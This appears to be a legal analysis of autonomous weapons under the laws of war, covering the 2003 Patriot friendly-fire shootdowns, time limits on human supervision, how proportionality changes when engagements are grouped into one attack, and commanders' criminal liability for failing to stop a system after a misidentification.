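This helps only if someone finds out what the first strike hit. A munition that explodes on its target sends no pictures of the result, and a system without a communications link may report nothing until it returns. If another drone or an observer can look at the first target before the second engagement, the duty the ICRC describes to collect information during an attack seems to require the commander to arrange that check.

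### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery protecting an airfield in northern Kuwait shot down a British Tornado fighter-bomber and killed both crew members. The system had misclassified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over southern Iraq, killing the pilot.

The shootdowns show how a force can make a second fatal error ten days after a first, although they were not successive engagements after one activation. The victims were also allied aircrew, whereas Article 57(2)(b) concerns civilian harm and legally protected targets.

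Some evidence suggests that crews had a warning between the two shootdowns. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003), a short news item dated 1 April, blamed a suspected software flaw that caused the system to ignore identification signals from friendly aircraft. It also reported that a Patriot system had labelled an American F-16 hostile on 25 March but did not fire, and that crews were watching for more cases. The item is a weak source for the technical cause, but its date makes it useful evidence of what people suspected before the second shootdown.

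Commanders also took firmer measures, barring crews from putting launchers into fully automatic modes and telling pilots to use a more reliable, unencrypted identification signal, according to *Fact*, a National Interest article about American pilots' fear of the Patriot. The article mentions these orders after describing the second shootdown but does not date them. If commanders issued them only after that shootdown, the main change between the two shootdowns may have been that crews knew they should be careful.

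These crews found it difficult to be careful. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing which found that Patriot control officers had spent twelve years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied". A CNAS report on the Patriot's lessons attributes the shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures. According to SpaceNews, the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, put more weight on how work was divided between crews and machines, concluding that the systems had too much autonomy and that their crews should have played a greater role in choosing targets.

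Friendly flights also far outnumbered missile attacks. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* gives the board's figures for the first 30 days, when Patriots might have been expected to counter nine ballistic missile attacks while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. If the system had mistaken just one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms to nine real attacks. Even if the system almost always identified aircraft correctly, a crew could not safely assume that a missile warning was correct.

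Philip Coyle, a former director of testing at the Pentagon, argued that because the coalition controlled the air, Patriots needed "much more restrictive rules of engagement" if they could not tell an aircraft from a missile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. A rule against firing at aircraft would not have saved the Tornado, because the system had classified it as a missile. The rule would have had to restrict automatic fire at anything the system classified as a missile, which is harder to accept when real missiles may be incoming. A US Navy ship made a similar mistake in December 2024, when it shot down an American Super Hornet over the Red Sea after misidentifying it as a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI*. Both pilots ejected safely.

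### How many seconds a person needs

In the Tornado case, the operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact, according to *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, an article by the American policy group ARI. ARI proposes a delay of at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the engagement. Commanders could waive the delay, and it would not apply to defences against incoming munitions, some of which have to fire within milliseconds.

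The figure comes mostly from research on drivers who take back control from an automated car. Drivers who have less than about three seconds cannot form even a minimally useful picture of what is happening around them. Their understanding improves until about seven seconds, after which extra time helps less. ARI also cites research on combat identification (telling friend from enemy), in which delays of about ten seconds in position updates significantly reduced soldiers' effectiveness.

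These numbers are a rough guide at best. ARI reports no sample sizes and does not describe how the experiments worked, so it is hard to tell how much the results varied between people or situations. The combat research is also a poor basis for an upper limit on thinking time, because it measured the effect of old information rather than of time spent studying a live picture.

Driving is also an easier problem in most respects. A driver sees a familiar kind of scene and has to work out where the other cars are and where they are going. A commander may have to decide from a small image whether a truck is carrying ammunition or refugees, and then whether the expected harm is excessive. Seven seconds may be enough to see that there are people near the truck but not to judge what that means. But a trained operator who has been watching the same road for an hour already knows something about the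 scene, unlike a driver who has been reading a book, so the driving results could be too pessimistic for her.

More time would not help if the display were wrong. The board blamed the Patriot shootdowns partly on poor identification systems and the inability to combine data from different sensors. Five more seconds with a misleading display might only have made the operator trust it more.

The evidence is good enough to reject supervision by abort button when a system strikes a new target every two seconds, because the supervisor cannot judge each target before the shot. The supervisor can stop the series after seeing that something has gone wrong, which may protect later targets but not those already struck. A commander who relies on human supervision to meet her duty therefore has to slow the system down or make it pause between groups of targets.

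### Whether judgement before release is enough

Horowitz thinks talk of keeping a human "in the loop" creates a false standard, because it implies continuous oversight that even ordinary weapons do not have. He describes a future air-to-air missile that searches for its own target after launch, beyond radio contact. A commander authorises the use of force and an operator fires the missile, but nobody can overrule it afterwards. He thinks this involves a human decision just as firing today's radar-guided missiles does. He says the same of an uncrewed aircraft that is ordered to attack enemy bombers and could launch several missiles in one mission. The commander who sent it would be responsible for what it did.

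Kate Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, suggests a way to make the earlier judgement more careful. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) compares that judgement to an advance care directive, in which patients decide what treatment they want if they later become unable to choose. Commanders would work through a system's behaviour in simulations, then settle in advance what it may do. In the simulations, they could slow down fast engagements and speed up long, uneventful patrols, because people pay attention badly at both extremes. This is a problem for proposals for constant supervision, since an operator who has stared at an empty sea for nine hours may miss the one event that matters. Devitt does not claim to set legal requirements, and a directive can deal only with events that commanders foresaw or covered with a general instruction to stop.

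Horowitz is right that the law has never required someone to supervise every weapon until impact, but his comparison fits the missile better than the aircraft. A pilot with six ordinary missiles makes six decisions to fire, and can refuse to fire the fourth because of what happened to the third. The pilot therefore supervises the series, even though nobody supervises the missiles in flight. If an autonomous aircraft fires all six after one authorisation, no person makes the later decisions to fire, when an attacker would normally act on new information. Article 57(2)(b) exists because a decision that was lawful at launch can turn out to be wrong, so making that decision carefully does not fulfil the duty the article imposes.

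How much this matters depends on the target. When an aircraft attacks bombers at high altitude, the first attack may reveal little that bears on whether attacking the second bomber is lawful. Horowitz expects an autonomous tank to need extensive human oversight and a narrower mission, because it would face such varied targets and circumstances. He attributes this to the current state of technology. For a commander sending such a tank into a village, the oversight and narrower mission would also be feasible precautions, which the law would require.

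## Weighing civilian harm across several engagements

If a commander treats the strikes on a rocket launcher and an old supply truck as one attack, she can weigh the launcher's military value against the civilian deaths at the truck. Whether the law allows this depends on what counts as harm and advantage under the proportionality rule, and on how many strikes can be assessed together.

### The two sides of the balance

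Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I prohibits any attack that "may be expected to cause" incidental death or injury to civilians, damage to civilian objects, "or a combination thereof", if this harm is excessive compared with the "concrete and direct" military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Article 57(2)(a)(iii) requires people who plan or decide upon an attack not to launch it if it fails the same test. Both provisions concern what the attacker expects, so the actual result neither proves nor excuses a violation.

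Several governments disliked this rule when they negotiated it in the 1970s. According to Sari, some delegations feared that it would license the killing of civilians, while others thought a ban on all incidental harm unrealistic. They agreed on the rule after making it subject to the precautions in Article 57. An attacker can therefore break the law by causing more civilian harm than necessary, even if the expected harm is not excessive.

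A proportionality assessment covers a broad range of civilian harm. Chatham House (2018) counts disease as injury, includes damage to the natural environment, and sees no reason in principle to exclude mental harm. Gillard's *Some Reflections on the “Incidental Harm” Side of Proportionality Assessments* (2018) adds that the attacker must count all civilians, including its own nationals. It also notes that the treaty requires the military advantage to be "concrete and direct" but does not place that limit on the harm. Harm that occurs far away or months later still counts if the attacker could reasonably foresee it.

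The military advantage weighed against civilian harm must rest on more than hope or speculation. Gisel reports in *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities* that about twenty military, academic and government experts agreed on this at a 2016 meeting in Quebec. A commander who activates a weapon that searches for its own targets may hope that it will find a rocket launcher by the end of the week, but she cannot count the full value of destroying a launcher that may not be there.

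### Military advantage from the attack "as a whole"

According to Gisel, ten states, including the United Kingdom, France and Germany, declared when they ratified the Protocol that they understand military advantage as the advantage from the attack as a whole, "not only from isolated or particular parts". The US military's law of war manual takes a similar position.

The usual example is the Allied bombing before the Normandy landings in 1944. The Allies hit bridges, fuel dumps and airfields around the Pas de Calais, mainly to make the Germans expect a landing there. Destroying any one of those bridges did little for the deception, so its value is clear only from the raids as a whole. The ICRC's 1987 Commentary on the Protocol treats the declarations as redundant because a concerted attack in many places can sensibly be judged only as a whole.

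It is harder to say where an attack as a whole ends. One legal writer cited by Gisel extends it to the entire military campaign. The Quebec experts thought it had to remain a finite operation with defined limits, and Gillard finds agreement that an attack is neither a single strike nor a whole campaign. In the trial of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, prosecutors asked the Yugoslavia tribunal to assess each shelling and sniping incident separately. The majority of the judges did so for at least one incident, the shelling of a football tournament attended by about 200 people, including soldiers and many children.

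The declarations are also unclear about how a commander should assess the attack as a whole once she has identified it. She could pool the strikes, comparing their total advantage with their total harm. Or she could judge each strike separately, valuing it by what it contributes to the larger attack. The Quebec experts seem to have had the second method in mind, because Gisel records the suggestion that the relevant advantage is that of the specific attack, assessed in light of the attack as a whole. Under this method, the Allies could count the deception as part of the advantage of bombing a bridge near Calais, but a commander could not excuse one strike because an unrelated strike went well.

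### Whether harm must cover the same whole

The declarations mention only advantage, but Gillard argues that "attack" must mean the same thing when assessing civilian harm as when assessing advantage, because nothing in the wording of the rule suggests otherwise and a different reading would defeat its purpose. Suppose twenty strikes are each expected to kill three civilians. If a commander could compare the advantage of all twenty with the deaths from one, she could approve every strike without weighing the total of sixty deaths.

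Military advantage and civilian harm must also be counted over the same period. In 2006 talks on unexploded munitions, participants noted that unexploded bomblets might give an attacker a lasting advantage by keeping enemy troops out of an area. Gillard concludes that an attacker who counts this later advantage must also count the civilians the bomblets may injure later. By the same reasoning, a commander who counts the advantage from a week of an autonomous system's operation must also include the civilian harm from that week.

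Spain's military manual, quoted in *Proportionality and precautions in attack* (2017), compares the foreseeable damage that "the attack will cause" with the advantage from "the attack as a whole". A lawyer could argue that the two phrases differ in scope because only the second includes "as a whole", but the natural reading is that both refer to the same attack.

### What pooling does when values simply add

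A simple model shows how much depends on how engagements are grouped. Let engagement i have expected civilian harm hᵢ and expected military advantage aᵢ, and call the harm excessive when hᵢ > k × aᵢ, where k is the amount of harm that one unit of advantage can justify. The model shows only the logic of grouping, because the law contains no such ratio. Gisel quotes an Israeli military manual that says there is no set formula and calls the comparison "a question of degree".

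If every engagement passes, then every hᵢ is at most k × aᵢ. Adding these up, the total harm is at most k times the total advantage, so the group passes as well. The reverse does not hold. In this example k is one half, and one activation leads to four engagements:

| Engagement | Advantage | Most harm allowed | Expected harm | Result alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar in a field | 10 | 5 | 1 | Passes |
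| Fuel truck close to the radar | 2 | 1 | 2 | Excessive |
| Armoured vehicle on an empty road | 6 | 3 | 0 | Passes |
| Supply truck in a village | 2 | 1 | 4 | Excessive |
| All four together | 20 | 10 | 7 | Passes |

Striking the radar and the armoured vehicle adds so little expected civilian harm that the combined total remains acceptable even with the strike in the village included, although destroying them does not make that strike more useful. If the commander leaves out the supply truck, the expected harm falls from 7 to 3 and she loses only a tenth of the advantage.

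The duty to minimise harm through the choice of means and methods, in Article 57(2)(a)(ii), may require the commander to keep the system out of the village by redrawing its search area. An EJIL: Talk! *Joint Symposium* on the Chatham House paper makes the general point that the proportionality rule should not be applied in isolation, because it is one of several rules that implement the duty of constant care. But precautions protect civilians less here than a separate assessment of each strike would. A commander can argue that excluding the village was not feasible for military reasons, whereas no such reason would make an attack lawful if its expected harm was excessive.

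In this model, pooling engagements can only help the attacker, because if each engagement passes on its own, the group passes too. This no longer holds when the values don't simply add up across engagements.

### Two bridges and one trapped column

The earlier example of an enemy column between two bridges fits the same model. Destroying one bridge gives a military advantage of 2, but destroying both traps the column and gives an advantage of 20. Each strike is expected to cause 4 units of civilian harm. With k still at one half, either strike alone is excessive because the limit is 1 unit of harm. Together, the strikes are expected to cause 8 units, which is within the limit of 10.

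The pooled result seems right here because the commander needs both strikes to achieve a single aim. The Quebec experts discussed a larger example, an attack on all the enemy's aircraft, airfields and radars. Destroying some of them weakens the enemy's air force, but destroying all of them gives the attacker air supremacy, which opens military options across the theatre.

A commander who values each bridge in context can also count most of the same advantage twice. Given that the other bridge will fall, each strike raises the advantage from 2 to 20, so each seems to contribute 18 and could justify 9 units of harm. If each strike were expected to cause 7 units, both would pass, but the total harm would be 14, and trapping the column justifies only 10. When strikes depend on each other, she therefore has to check the total harm against the total advantage, as well as checking each strike in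 context.

The result also depends on the first strike succeeding. If the first bridge is still standing, it may no longer be possible to trap the column, and the second strike is again worth 2. The commander would then have to cancel it. An autonomous system that moves on to the second bridge without checking whether the first was destroyed may cause harm for an advantage that is no longer available.

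The military advantage gained from each strike can also shrink during a series of engagements. The ICRC points out that the value of destroying identical objects changes with the wider military situation. Destroying the fifth tank may bring much less advantage than destroying the first if the enemy has begun to withdraw, and a commander who gives every tank the same value when activating the system will overlook this.

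### Two substations and one water supply

Civilian harm can compound across engagements. Gillard describes how an attack that damages electricity generation and distribution can stop water purification and lead to an outbreak of waterborne disease. A town can often cope with losing part of its power supply, so the harm can depend on the number and order of strikes.

Suppose an armoured vehicle with a military value of 6 is parked beside each of a town's two electrical substations. Wrecking one substation causes 1 unit of harm, a short outage, because engineers can reroute the current. Wrecking both causes 12 units, because the town's water pumps stop for weeks. Each strike is allowed 3 units of harm, so either is acceptable on its own. Together they are allowed 6 units but cause 12, so the combined harm is excessive.

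In this case grouping the engagements protects civilians, and it could do the same for a town's clinics. If blast damage closes one of three clinics, patients have to walk further, but if it closes all three, some will die of injuries and illnesses that are easy to treat. This is an exception to the Asser Institute's general observation that humanitarian interests favour a narrow reading of "attack".

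A commander who assesses the strikes separately can still reach the right answer if she knows what the first strike did. Once one substation is out, destroying the vehicle beside the other would add 11 units of harm, but that strike can justify only 3. Separate assessments fail when she makes both before activation and assumes in each that the other substation is working. They also fail when two commanders send systems into the same town without telling each other.

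### Twenty engagements with a 2 per cent error rate

So far the model has assumed that the system hits what it is meant to hit. Suppose instead that each engagement carries a 2 per cent chance that the system has misidentified a civilian vehicle as a target. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one mistake in twenty engagements is:

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33

The chance of at least one mistake rises from one in fifty for a single engagement to one in three for a series of twenty, but this does not by itself make the series disproportionate. If a mistake kills four civilians on average, the expected deaths rise from 0.08 for each engagement to 1.6 for the series. If the advantages also add up, the total advantage grows about twentyfold as well, in proportion to the expected harm.

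Assessing engagements together matters much more if commanders leave unlikely harm out of the assessment. Sari describes the rule as covering harm that is "probable or likely to occur". A strict reading would exclude a 2 per cent risk of misidentifying civilians from every separate assessment. Over fifty engagements, the chance of attacking misidentified civilians at least once is about 64 per cent, yet a commander who assessed each engagement separately would have counted none of this harm.

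It would be better to multiply each possible harm by its probability, as some of the Quebec experts did for military advantage. In their example, a 50 per cent chance that an enemy commander will be in a building raises the value of attacking it, but by less than if his presence were certain. Gisel notes that experts applied the same reasoning to civilians who might be inside. A 2 per cent risk would then have a small weight in every engagement, and dividing the series into smaller attacks would not remove it.

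### Errors that share a cause

The 33 per cent figure is correct only if the errors are independent, which is doubtful for engagements by one system on one day. The system uses the same sensors, software and target profile each time, often in the same weather. If fog makes a school bus look like an armoured vehicle at 09.00, it will probably do so again at 09.20.

Suppose the system makes no mistakes on nine days out of ten, but misidentifies one target in five on the tenth, when there is fog. Its average error rate is still 2 per cent. If a commander does not know the forecast, the chance of at least one mistake in twenty engagements on the same day falls to about 10 per cent, because most days are safe. But on a foggy day she should expect four mistakes. The average is 0.4 mistakes per twenty engagements whether errors are spread evenly across days or concentrated on foggy ones, so she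 cannot tell which kind of weapon she has from a test report that gives only the average.

A first mistake is then a strong reason to stop, as it is with drones that may share a hidden fault. On a foggy day, stopping after the first mistake would avoid about three of the four expected mistakes, and checking the weather before activation might avoid all four.

The enemy can also create a common cause of error across engagements. The ICRC lists hacking, spoofing, other countermeasures and unforeseen interactions with other weapon systems among the reasons why autonomous weapons are less reliable in war than in peacetime. An enemy who learns how to make a lorry look like a tank to a particular sensor will probably do it again. If civilians drive some of those lorries, the error rate from peacetime tests is of very little use to the commander.

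### Whether a mistake counts as incidental harm

All of these calculations count a strike on a misidentified civilian vehicle as incidental harm. Lawyers disagree about this, because incidental harm is what civilians suffer from an attack on something else, and a bus that the system selected and struck was, in one sense, the target.

Sari's work on the meaning of "incidental" offers some support for counting harm from engagements that harm only civilians. He argues that an attack can consist of several acts of violence, some of which harm only civilians. When gunners adjust their fire onto a military target, their early shells may land on houses, and he treats that damage as incidental because the shots are an integral part of attacking the target. In the Gotovina case, trial judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal applied the proportionality rule to artillery fire at military objectives in residential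 areas, including shells that were likely to miss. The appeal judges later reversed some of the trial judges' findings, but Sari thinks their reasons do not affect this point. Mines resemble autonomous weapons more closely than artillery does. A civilian may set off a mine when no soldier is nearby, yet the 1996 mine protocol treats the expected harm as incidental and applies the proportionality rule to it.

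The comparison between an autonomous system's mistaken strike and a stray artillery shell is imperfect, because the shell misses its crew's target, while the system accurately hits a target it selected wrongly. The comparison also works only if the attack includes more than that one engagement, since otherwise there is no other part of the attack to which the harm could be incidental.

How strikes are grouped into attacks would matter even more under Luigi Daniele's view that civilian harm is incidental only if it is the lesser effect of an attack. A strike on a bus has no military effect, so on its own it would fall outside the proportionality rule. If it were treated as one of twenty strikes in a single attack, the civilian harm might count as a lesser effect. Sari disputes this view, arguing that "incidental" means an undesired by-product and implies no particular ratio of civilian to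 military damage.

The alternative is to deal with misidentification under distinction and precautions. The ICRC considers an attack indiscriminate if the user could expect civilian vehicles to trigger the system, or if she does not know what else might trigger it. No amount of military advantage can justify an indiscriminate attack, so this approach protects civilians better than weighing expected harm against military advantage. But the ICRC can hardly mean that any foreseeable chance of error makes an attack indiscriminate, since all sensors and soldiers make some mistakes. It gives no figure for how likely an error must be to count as expected. A 2 per cent risk of error might not be enough in one engagement, but the combined risk over fifty such engagements very probably would be.

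The law gives some protection to attackers who make honest mistakes. According to Sari, it is generally accepted that an attack on misidentified civilians is not indiscriminate, at least when the attacker took all feasible steps to verify the target. German federal prosecutors went further in the case of a German colonel who ordered an air strike near Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2009. They held that the proportionality rule did not apply, despite the civilian deaths, because the colonel had expected no incidental harm.

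Neither argument applies to a commander who knows her weapon's error rate. A soldier who mistakes a bus for an army truck has a false belief about that particular vehicle. A commander who activates a system with a 2 per cent error rate has no such false belief. She knows that about one engagement in fifty will probably be wrong, but not which one, so she cannot say that she expected no civilian harm.

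If misidentification never counted as incidental harm, and verification excused every remaining mistake, no legal assessment would account for the known 2 per cent error rate. That is a strong reason to include it in the balance, but weighing it should be a minimum. The commander still has to reduce the error rate where feasible, and if she expects the system to strike civilian vehicles regularly, the ICRC's argument that the attack is indiscriminate becomes much more persuasive.

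Grouping engagements together cannot excuse deliberate attacks on civilians. In the Katanga case, the International Criminal Court found that fighters who attacked the Congolese village of Bogoro in 2003 had targeted both military objectives and civilians. Sari points out that the presence of lawful targets in the same attack did not make the killings of civilians incidental.

### The ICRC's test for related strikes

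The ICRC treats each engagement by an autonomous weapon as a separate attack, but it lets a commander consider the wider operation when the strikes are related. Its example is a complex air attack on an enemy's air-defence system, in which loitering munitions search for radars. The commander may judge the value of each radar strike in light of the whole operation, including strikes by other weapons. The radars belong to one composite military objective, and destroying one helps only if the attacker also deals with enough of the others.

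Without a relationship of this kind, the commander must assess the advantage of each strike separately. The four engagements in the table seem to share only the system that carried them out, so the ICRC would not count the radar's value in justifying the strike in the village. A commander who sends a system to destroy "any armoured vehicle" often cannot establish such a relationship in advance, because she does not know which vehicles it will find or whether they belong to the same unit.

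The air-defence example concerns only military advantage, but civilian harm can also compound across strikes. If the munitions search for radars in a city, each strike may cause acceptable damage while the strikes together leave a district without power. Requiring every possible strike to be proportionate does not necessarily prevent this, even if the commander assumes the worst about each one. The ICRC also wants limits on the number of strikes in a single operation, and compounding harm is a good reason for them.

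### Counting by target, proximity and activation

The choice of unit changes the result in most of these examples, and not always in the same direction. The proximity column follows the test in *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack*, under which engagements close together in time and space form one attack. The bridges are twenty kilometres apart and the substations are at opposite ends of the town.

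| Example | By target | By proximity | By activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four engagements in the first table | Fuel truck and supply truck excessive | Only supply truck excessive | Nothing excessive |
| Two bridges, harm of 4 each | Both excessive, unless valued in context | Both excessive, unless valued in context | Passes |
| Two substations | Passes, unless the commander allows for compounding harm | Probably the same | Excessive |
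| Chance of a mistake at 2 per cent per engagement, if independent | 2 per cent | About 8 per cent for a group of four | About 33 per cent for twenty |

Proximity gives a sensible result for the supply truck, because the people in the village have no connection with the radar in the field. It is arguably too permissive for the fuel truck. The attack on that truck passes only because the truck is close to something valuable, and the commander might have spared it without affecting the strike on the radar.

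The substations are a more serious problem for the proximity test. They may be too far apart for strikes on them to count as one attack, but they power the same water pumps. Because the harm spreads through pipes and cables, proximity is a poor guide to who will lose their water, even though it is a good guide to who might be hurt by an explosion. A commander using this test would need to check separately whether her attacks affect the same infrastructure.

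Counting by activation accounts for the combined harm of striking the substations if one system strikes both, but it also permits the strike on the supply truck. Under this method, the order of the strikes can change the result. Suppose the system attacks the other three targets first. When it reaches the village, the remaining advantage is only 2, but the expected harm is still 4. The treaty's words "expected" and "anticipated" refer to the future, which suggests that the commander should compare the remaining harm and advantage and cancel the strike. The Quebec experts rejected the idea that damage throughout a campaign could affect the assessment of a particular attack. This gives some support to excluding past harm, although they were not discussing earlier strikes within the same attack.

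If the system reaches the village first, the other three strikes are still to come, so the series as a whole passes. The villagers' protection would therefore depend on the route and on whether anyone could still stop the system, because a commander who has lost contact cannot repeat the comparison made at activation, when the other strikes offset the supply truck's poor balance of military advantage against civilian harm.

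## The commander's criminal responsibility for a later engagement

Commanders can break the law of armed conflict without committing a crime. If a commander fails to verify a target, or lets an attack continue when she should suspend it, her state may be held responsible for the breach. But neither Additional Protocol I nor the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes failing to take precautions a crime in itself (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, SIPRI, 2022).

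War crimes are a smaller group of serious violations for which courts can punish individuals. The prosecutor must prove that the accused did what the definition of the crime describes, with the required state of mind. Judges may still infer from a missed precaution that the commander meant to hit civilians.

### Launching a disproportionate attack

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions and the Rome Statute define the crime of disproportionate attack in slightly different terms. The Protocol classes its version as a "grave breach", which states must investigate and prosecute.

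| Element | Rome Statute, Article 8(2)(b)(iv) | Additional Protocol I, Article 85(3)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Launching an attack | Launching an indiscriminate attack that affects civilians or civilian objects |
| Expected civilian harm | "Clearly excessive" | "Excessive" |
| Military advantage | "Concrete and direct overall" | "Concrete and direct" |
| State of mind | Intentionally, knowing that the attack will cause such harm | Wilfully, knowing that the attack will cause such harm |
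| Result | None required | Death or serious injury |

The words "clearly" and "overall" make the Rome Statute's version of the crime harder to prove. Some experts think "overall" requires judges to give more weight to the context of an attack, which could help a commander who wants to weigh one bad strike against several good ones. But the Rome Statute does not require the prosecutor to show that anyone died. Under the Protocol, the prosecutor must link the deaths to the attack, which Bo and colleagues expect to be difficult when nobody can reconstruct how a system reached its decision.

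Both definitions concern incidental harm. When a system mistakes a bus for an army truck, lawyers disagree about whether the deaths are incidental, so a prosecutor might charge the commander with attacking civilians instead. Both treaties contain that crime, but neither has a separate crime of attacking indiscriminately. Bo (2022), in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes how judges have treated indiscriminate attacks as attacks on civilians, as the Yugoslavia tribunal did in Blaškić and Galić and the ICC's trial judges did in Ntaganda. She notes that the crime doesn't fit these attacks well, because someone who attacks indiscriminately has usually taken a risk with civilians' lives without intending to target them.

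The law has a larger gap in civil wars. Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, points out that the Rome Statute's list of war crimes for internal conflicts omits disproportionate attacks. The ICC therefore could not convict a commander of this crime if she destroyed a rebel truck knowing that the civilian harm would be clearly excessive. It could still try her for deliberately attacking civilians, and a national court might be able to apply a broader law.

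### Four engagements after one activation

Suppose two states are at war, and at 08.00 a commander activates a system to destroy army trucks along thirty kilometres of road. Testing has given her no reason to distrust it. At 08.30 it destroys an army truck. At 09.00 it misidentifies a minibus as an army truck and kills six civilians. Ten minutes later, an observer tells her about the error and the deaths. She has a working link and could stop the system with a single command, but she lets it continue. It destroys another army truck at 09.40. At 10.15 it hits a second minibus, killing nine people.

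The commander has probably committed no crime by 09.00, because she had no idea that the system would attack a minibus. Her criminal responsibility depends on the fourth engagement.

If activation is the only attack, she launched it at 08.00, and a court must judge the launch by what she knew then, not by what she learned at 09.10. She may have breached the duty to suspend the attack, but she is no more guilty of *launching* a disproportionate attack than if all four vehicles had belonged to the army.

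If each engagement is an attack, the fourth began an hour after she heard about the first minibus, so she had the relevant information in time. But she took no action on the system between 09.10 and 10.15. Criminal law normally requires the guilty act and the guilty state of mind to coincide, and her last act was at 08.00. Treating each engagement as a separate attack therefore helps the prosecutor only if leaving a system switched on can amount to launching its next attack.

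The ICRC's theory treats the four strikes as four attacks but dates them all from activation. If an attack is launched when it begins, the commander launched all four at 08.00, when she knew nothing, and the prosecutor is no better off than if the strikes were a single attack. The ICRC developed the theory to make commanders take precautions early, so it would be perverse if it also protected a commander who ignored a later warning.

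### Whether leaving the system on is an act

Gaeta argues that the person who uses an autonomous weapon performs the act of attacking, even though an algorithm identifies and selects the target. This holds even if the weapon malfunctions, just as a gunner has still fired a shell that veers off course and lands on a house. The doubt in such a case is about what the gunner knew. She also suggests that "directing" an attack covers every step of the decision-making, whereas "launching" one seems limited to the actual use of violence. On that reading, the commander launched the fourth attack at 10.15.

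This settles who launched the attack, but not whether knowledge she acquired after her last act is enough for criminal responsibility. National courts have faced the same problem in ordinary criminal cases. In 1968 an English court upheld the assault conviction of a driver, Fagan, who had accidentally stopped his car on a policeman's foot and then refused to move it. The judges treated the whole episode as one continuing act, which became criminal when he decided to leave the car there. In 1983 the House of Lords upheld the arson conviction of a squatter, Miller, who had fallen asleep with a lit cigarette, woken to find his mattress smouldering and moved to another room. The judges held that he had a duty to deal with a danger he had created, so he could be convicted for failing to act.

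Miller is a better comparison for the commander's case than Fagan. A prosecutor would prefer Fagan, because a continuing act avoids all the difficulties of punishing omissions, and the system is carrying out the commander's orders only because she allows it to. But the car in Fagan rested on the same foot throughout, whereas the second minibus was a new target with different people inside. Fagan's reasoning would also cover a commander who has lost her link, since she does exactly as much between 09.10 and 10.15 as one who has a working link and ignores it. Nobody would say that the first is launching attacks all morning. The two differ only in that one could have stopped the system, which is the kind of distinction the law draws for omissions.

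The answer changes if the commander does anything to keep the mission going, such as extending the time limit at 09.20, sending the system a new search area, or pressing "continue" when prompted. She has then performed a new act, knowing about the first mistake. A court could treat the fourth engagement as an attack she launched, at least if it counts each engagement as a separate attack.

### Which law punishes the omission

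The definitions of these crimes use active verbs such as "launching" and "directing". According to Bo, a person can still commit a crime by omission in most national legal systems if she had a legal duty to prevent the harm. Article 86 of Additional Protocol I supports this for grave breaches, because it requires states to repress those that result from "a failure to act when under a duty to do so".

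The Rome Statute has no general clause on crimes by omission. Its drafters considered one but dropped it because delegates could not agree on the conditions. Scholars still disagree about whether the ICC can convict anyone of committing a crime by omission outside the special rule on superiors. Customary law is also uncertain. Bo and colleagues cite the view that states may punish such omissions but do not have to.

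Even where the law allows a commander to be prosecuted for failing to act, the prosecutor has to show that the commander had a duty to act and could have done so. The obvious candidate for that duty is the duty to suspend an attack, though the defence could argue that monitoring a machine is not the same as carrying out an attack. Failing to suspend an attack is not a crime in itself, but because the duty to suspend is meant to protect the same civilians as the criminal law, breaching it can make the commander's inaction criminal.

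How attacks are counted affects this argument. If the activation is one long attack, the commander cannot be charged with launching the fourth attack, but the charge of omission has its strongest basis, because the attack was plainly still going on at 09.10 and she had a duty to suspend it. If each engagement is a separate attack, the fourth had not yet begun, and the prosecutor must rely on her duty to cancel an attack she was about to make, or to verify its target.

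Omission liability also seems to be limited to crimes that require a result. The Protocol's grave breaches require death or serious injury, and the commander arguably caused nine deaths by failing to prevent them. The Rome Statute's crimes require only conduct, so the same reasoning is hard to apply to them. A national court applying the Protocol therefore seems better suited than the ICC to try this commander for her inaction.

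The commander had an hour, which was long enough to send a stop command. If the second minibus had come four seconds after the first, she could not have saved its passengers, and no court should convict her for failing to. Bo develops this argument in *Criminal Responsibility by Omission for Failures to Stop Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2023), which treats the ability to supervise, intervene and stop the weapon as a precondition for responsibility by omission in at least some cases. The paper proposes a new treaty obligation to ensure human control, because otherwise there may be nobody answerable for the attack.

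Without such an obligation, a commander could protect herself from this charge by using weapons that she cannot stop. A prosecutor would then have to prove that she already knew at 08.00 what the weapon would do. Governments had not dealt with this problem in their talks by July 2026. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) notes that the UN expert group's criteria for human control mostly followed the academic literature but left out the ability to intervene.

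Liability for omission matters even more when the shift changes. Suppose the commander goes home at 09.05 and her replacement receives the observer's report. The replacement never activated the system, so it is hard to see how she launched an attack, however attacks are counted. If the replacement is responsible for the strike on the second minibus, it is because she took over a duty to stop the system and ignored it.

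### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

The commander's state of mind after 09.10 could fall anywhere between malice and carelessness. For the crime of attacking civilians, courts treat the possibilities differently:

| What she thinks about the next engagements | Legal term | Additional Protocol I | Rome Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants the system to hit civilians | Direct intent | Enough | Enough |
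| She is practically certain that it will | Indirect intent | Enough | Enough |
| She sees a serious risk and lets the system continue | Recklessness, or *dolus eventualis* if she accepts the outcome | Enough, according to the ICRC and the Yugoslavia tribunal | Probably not enough, but disputed |
| She never thinks about the risk, though she should | Negligence | Not enough | Not enough |

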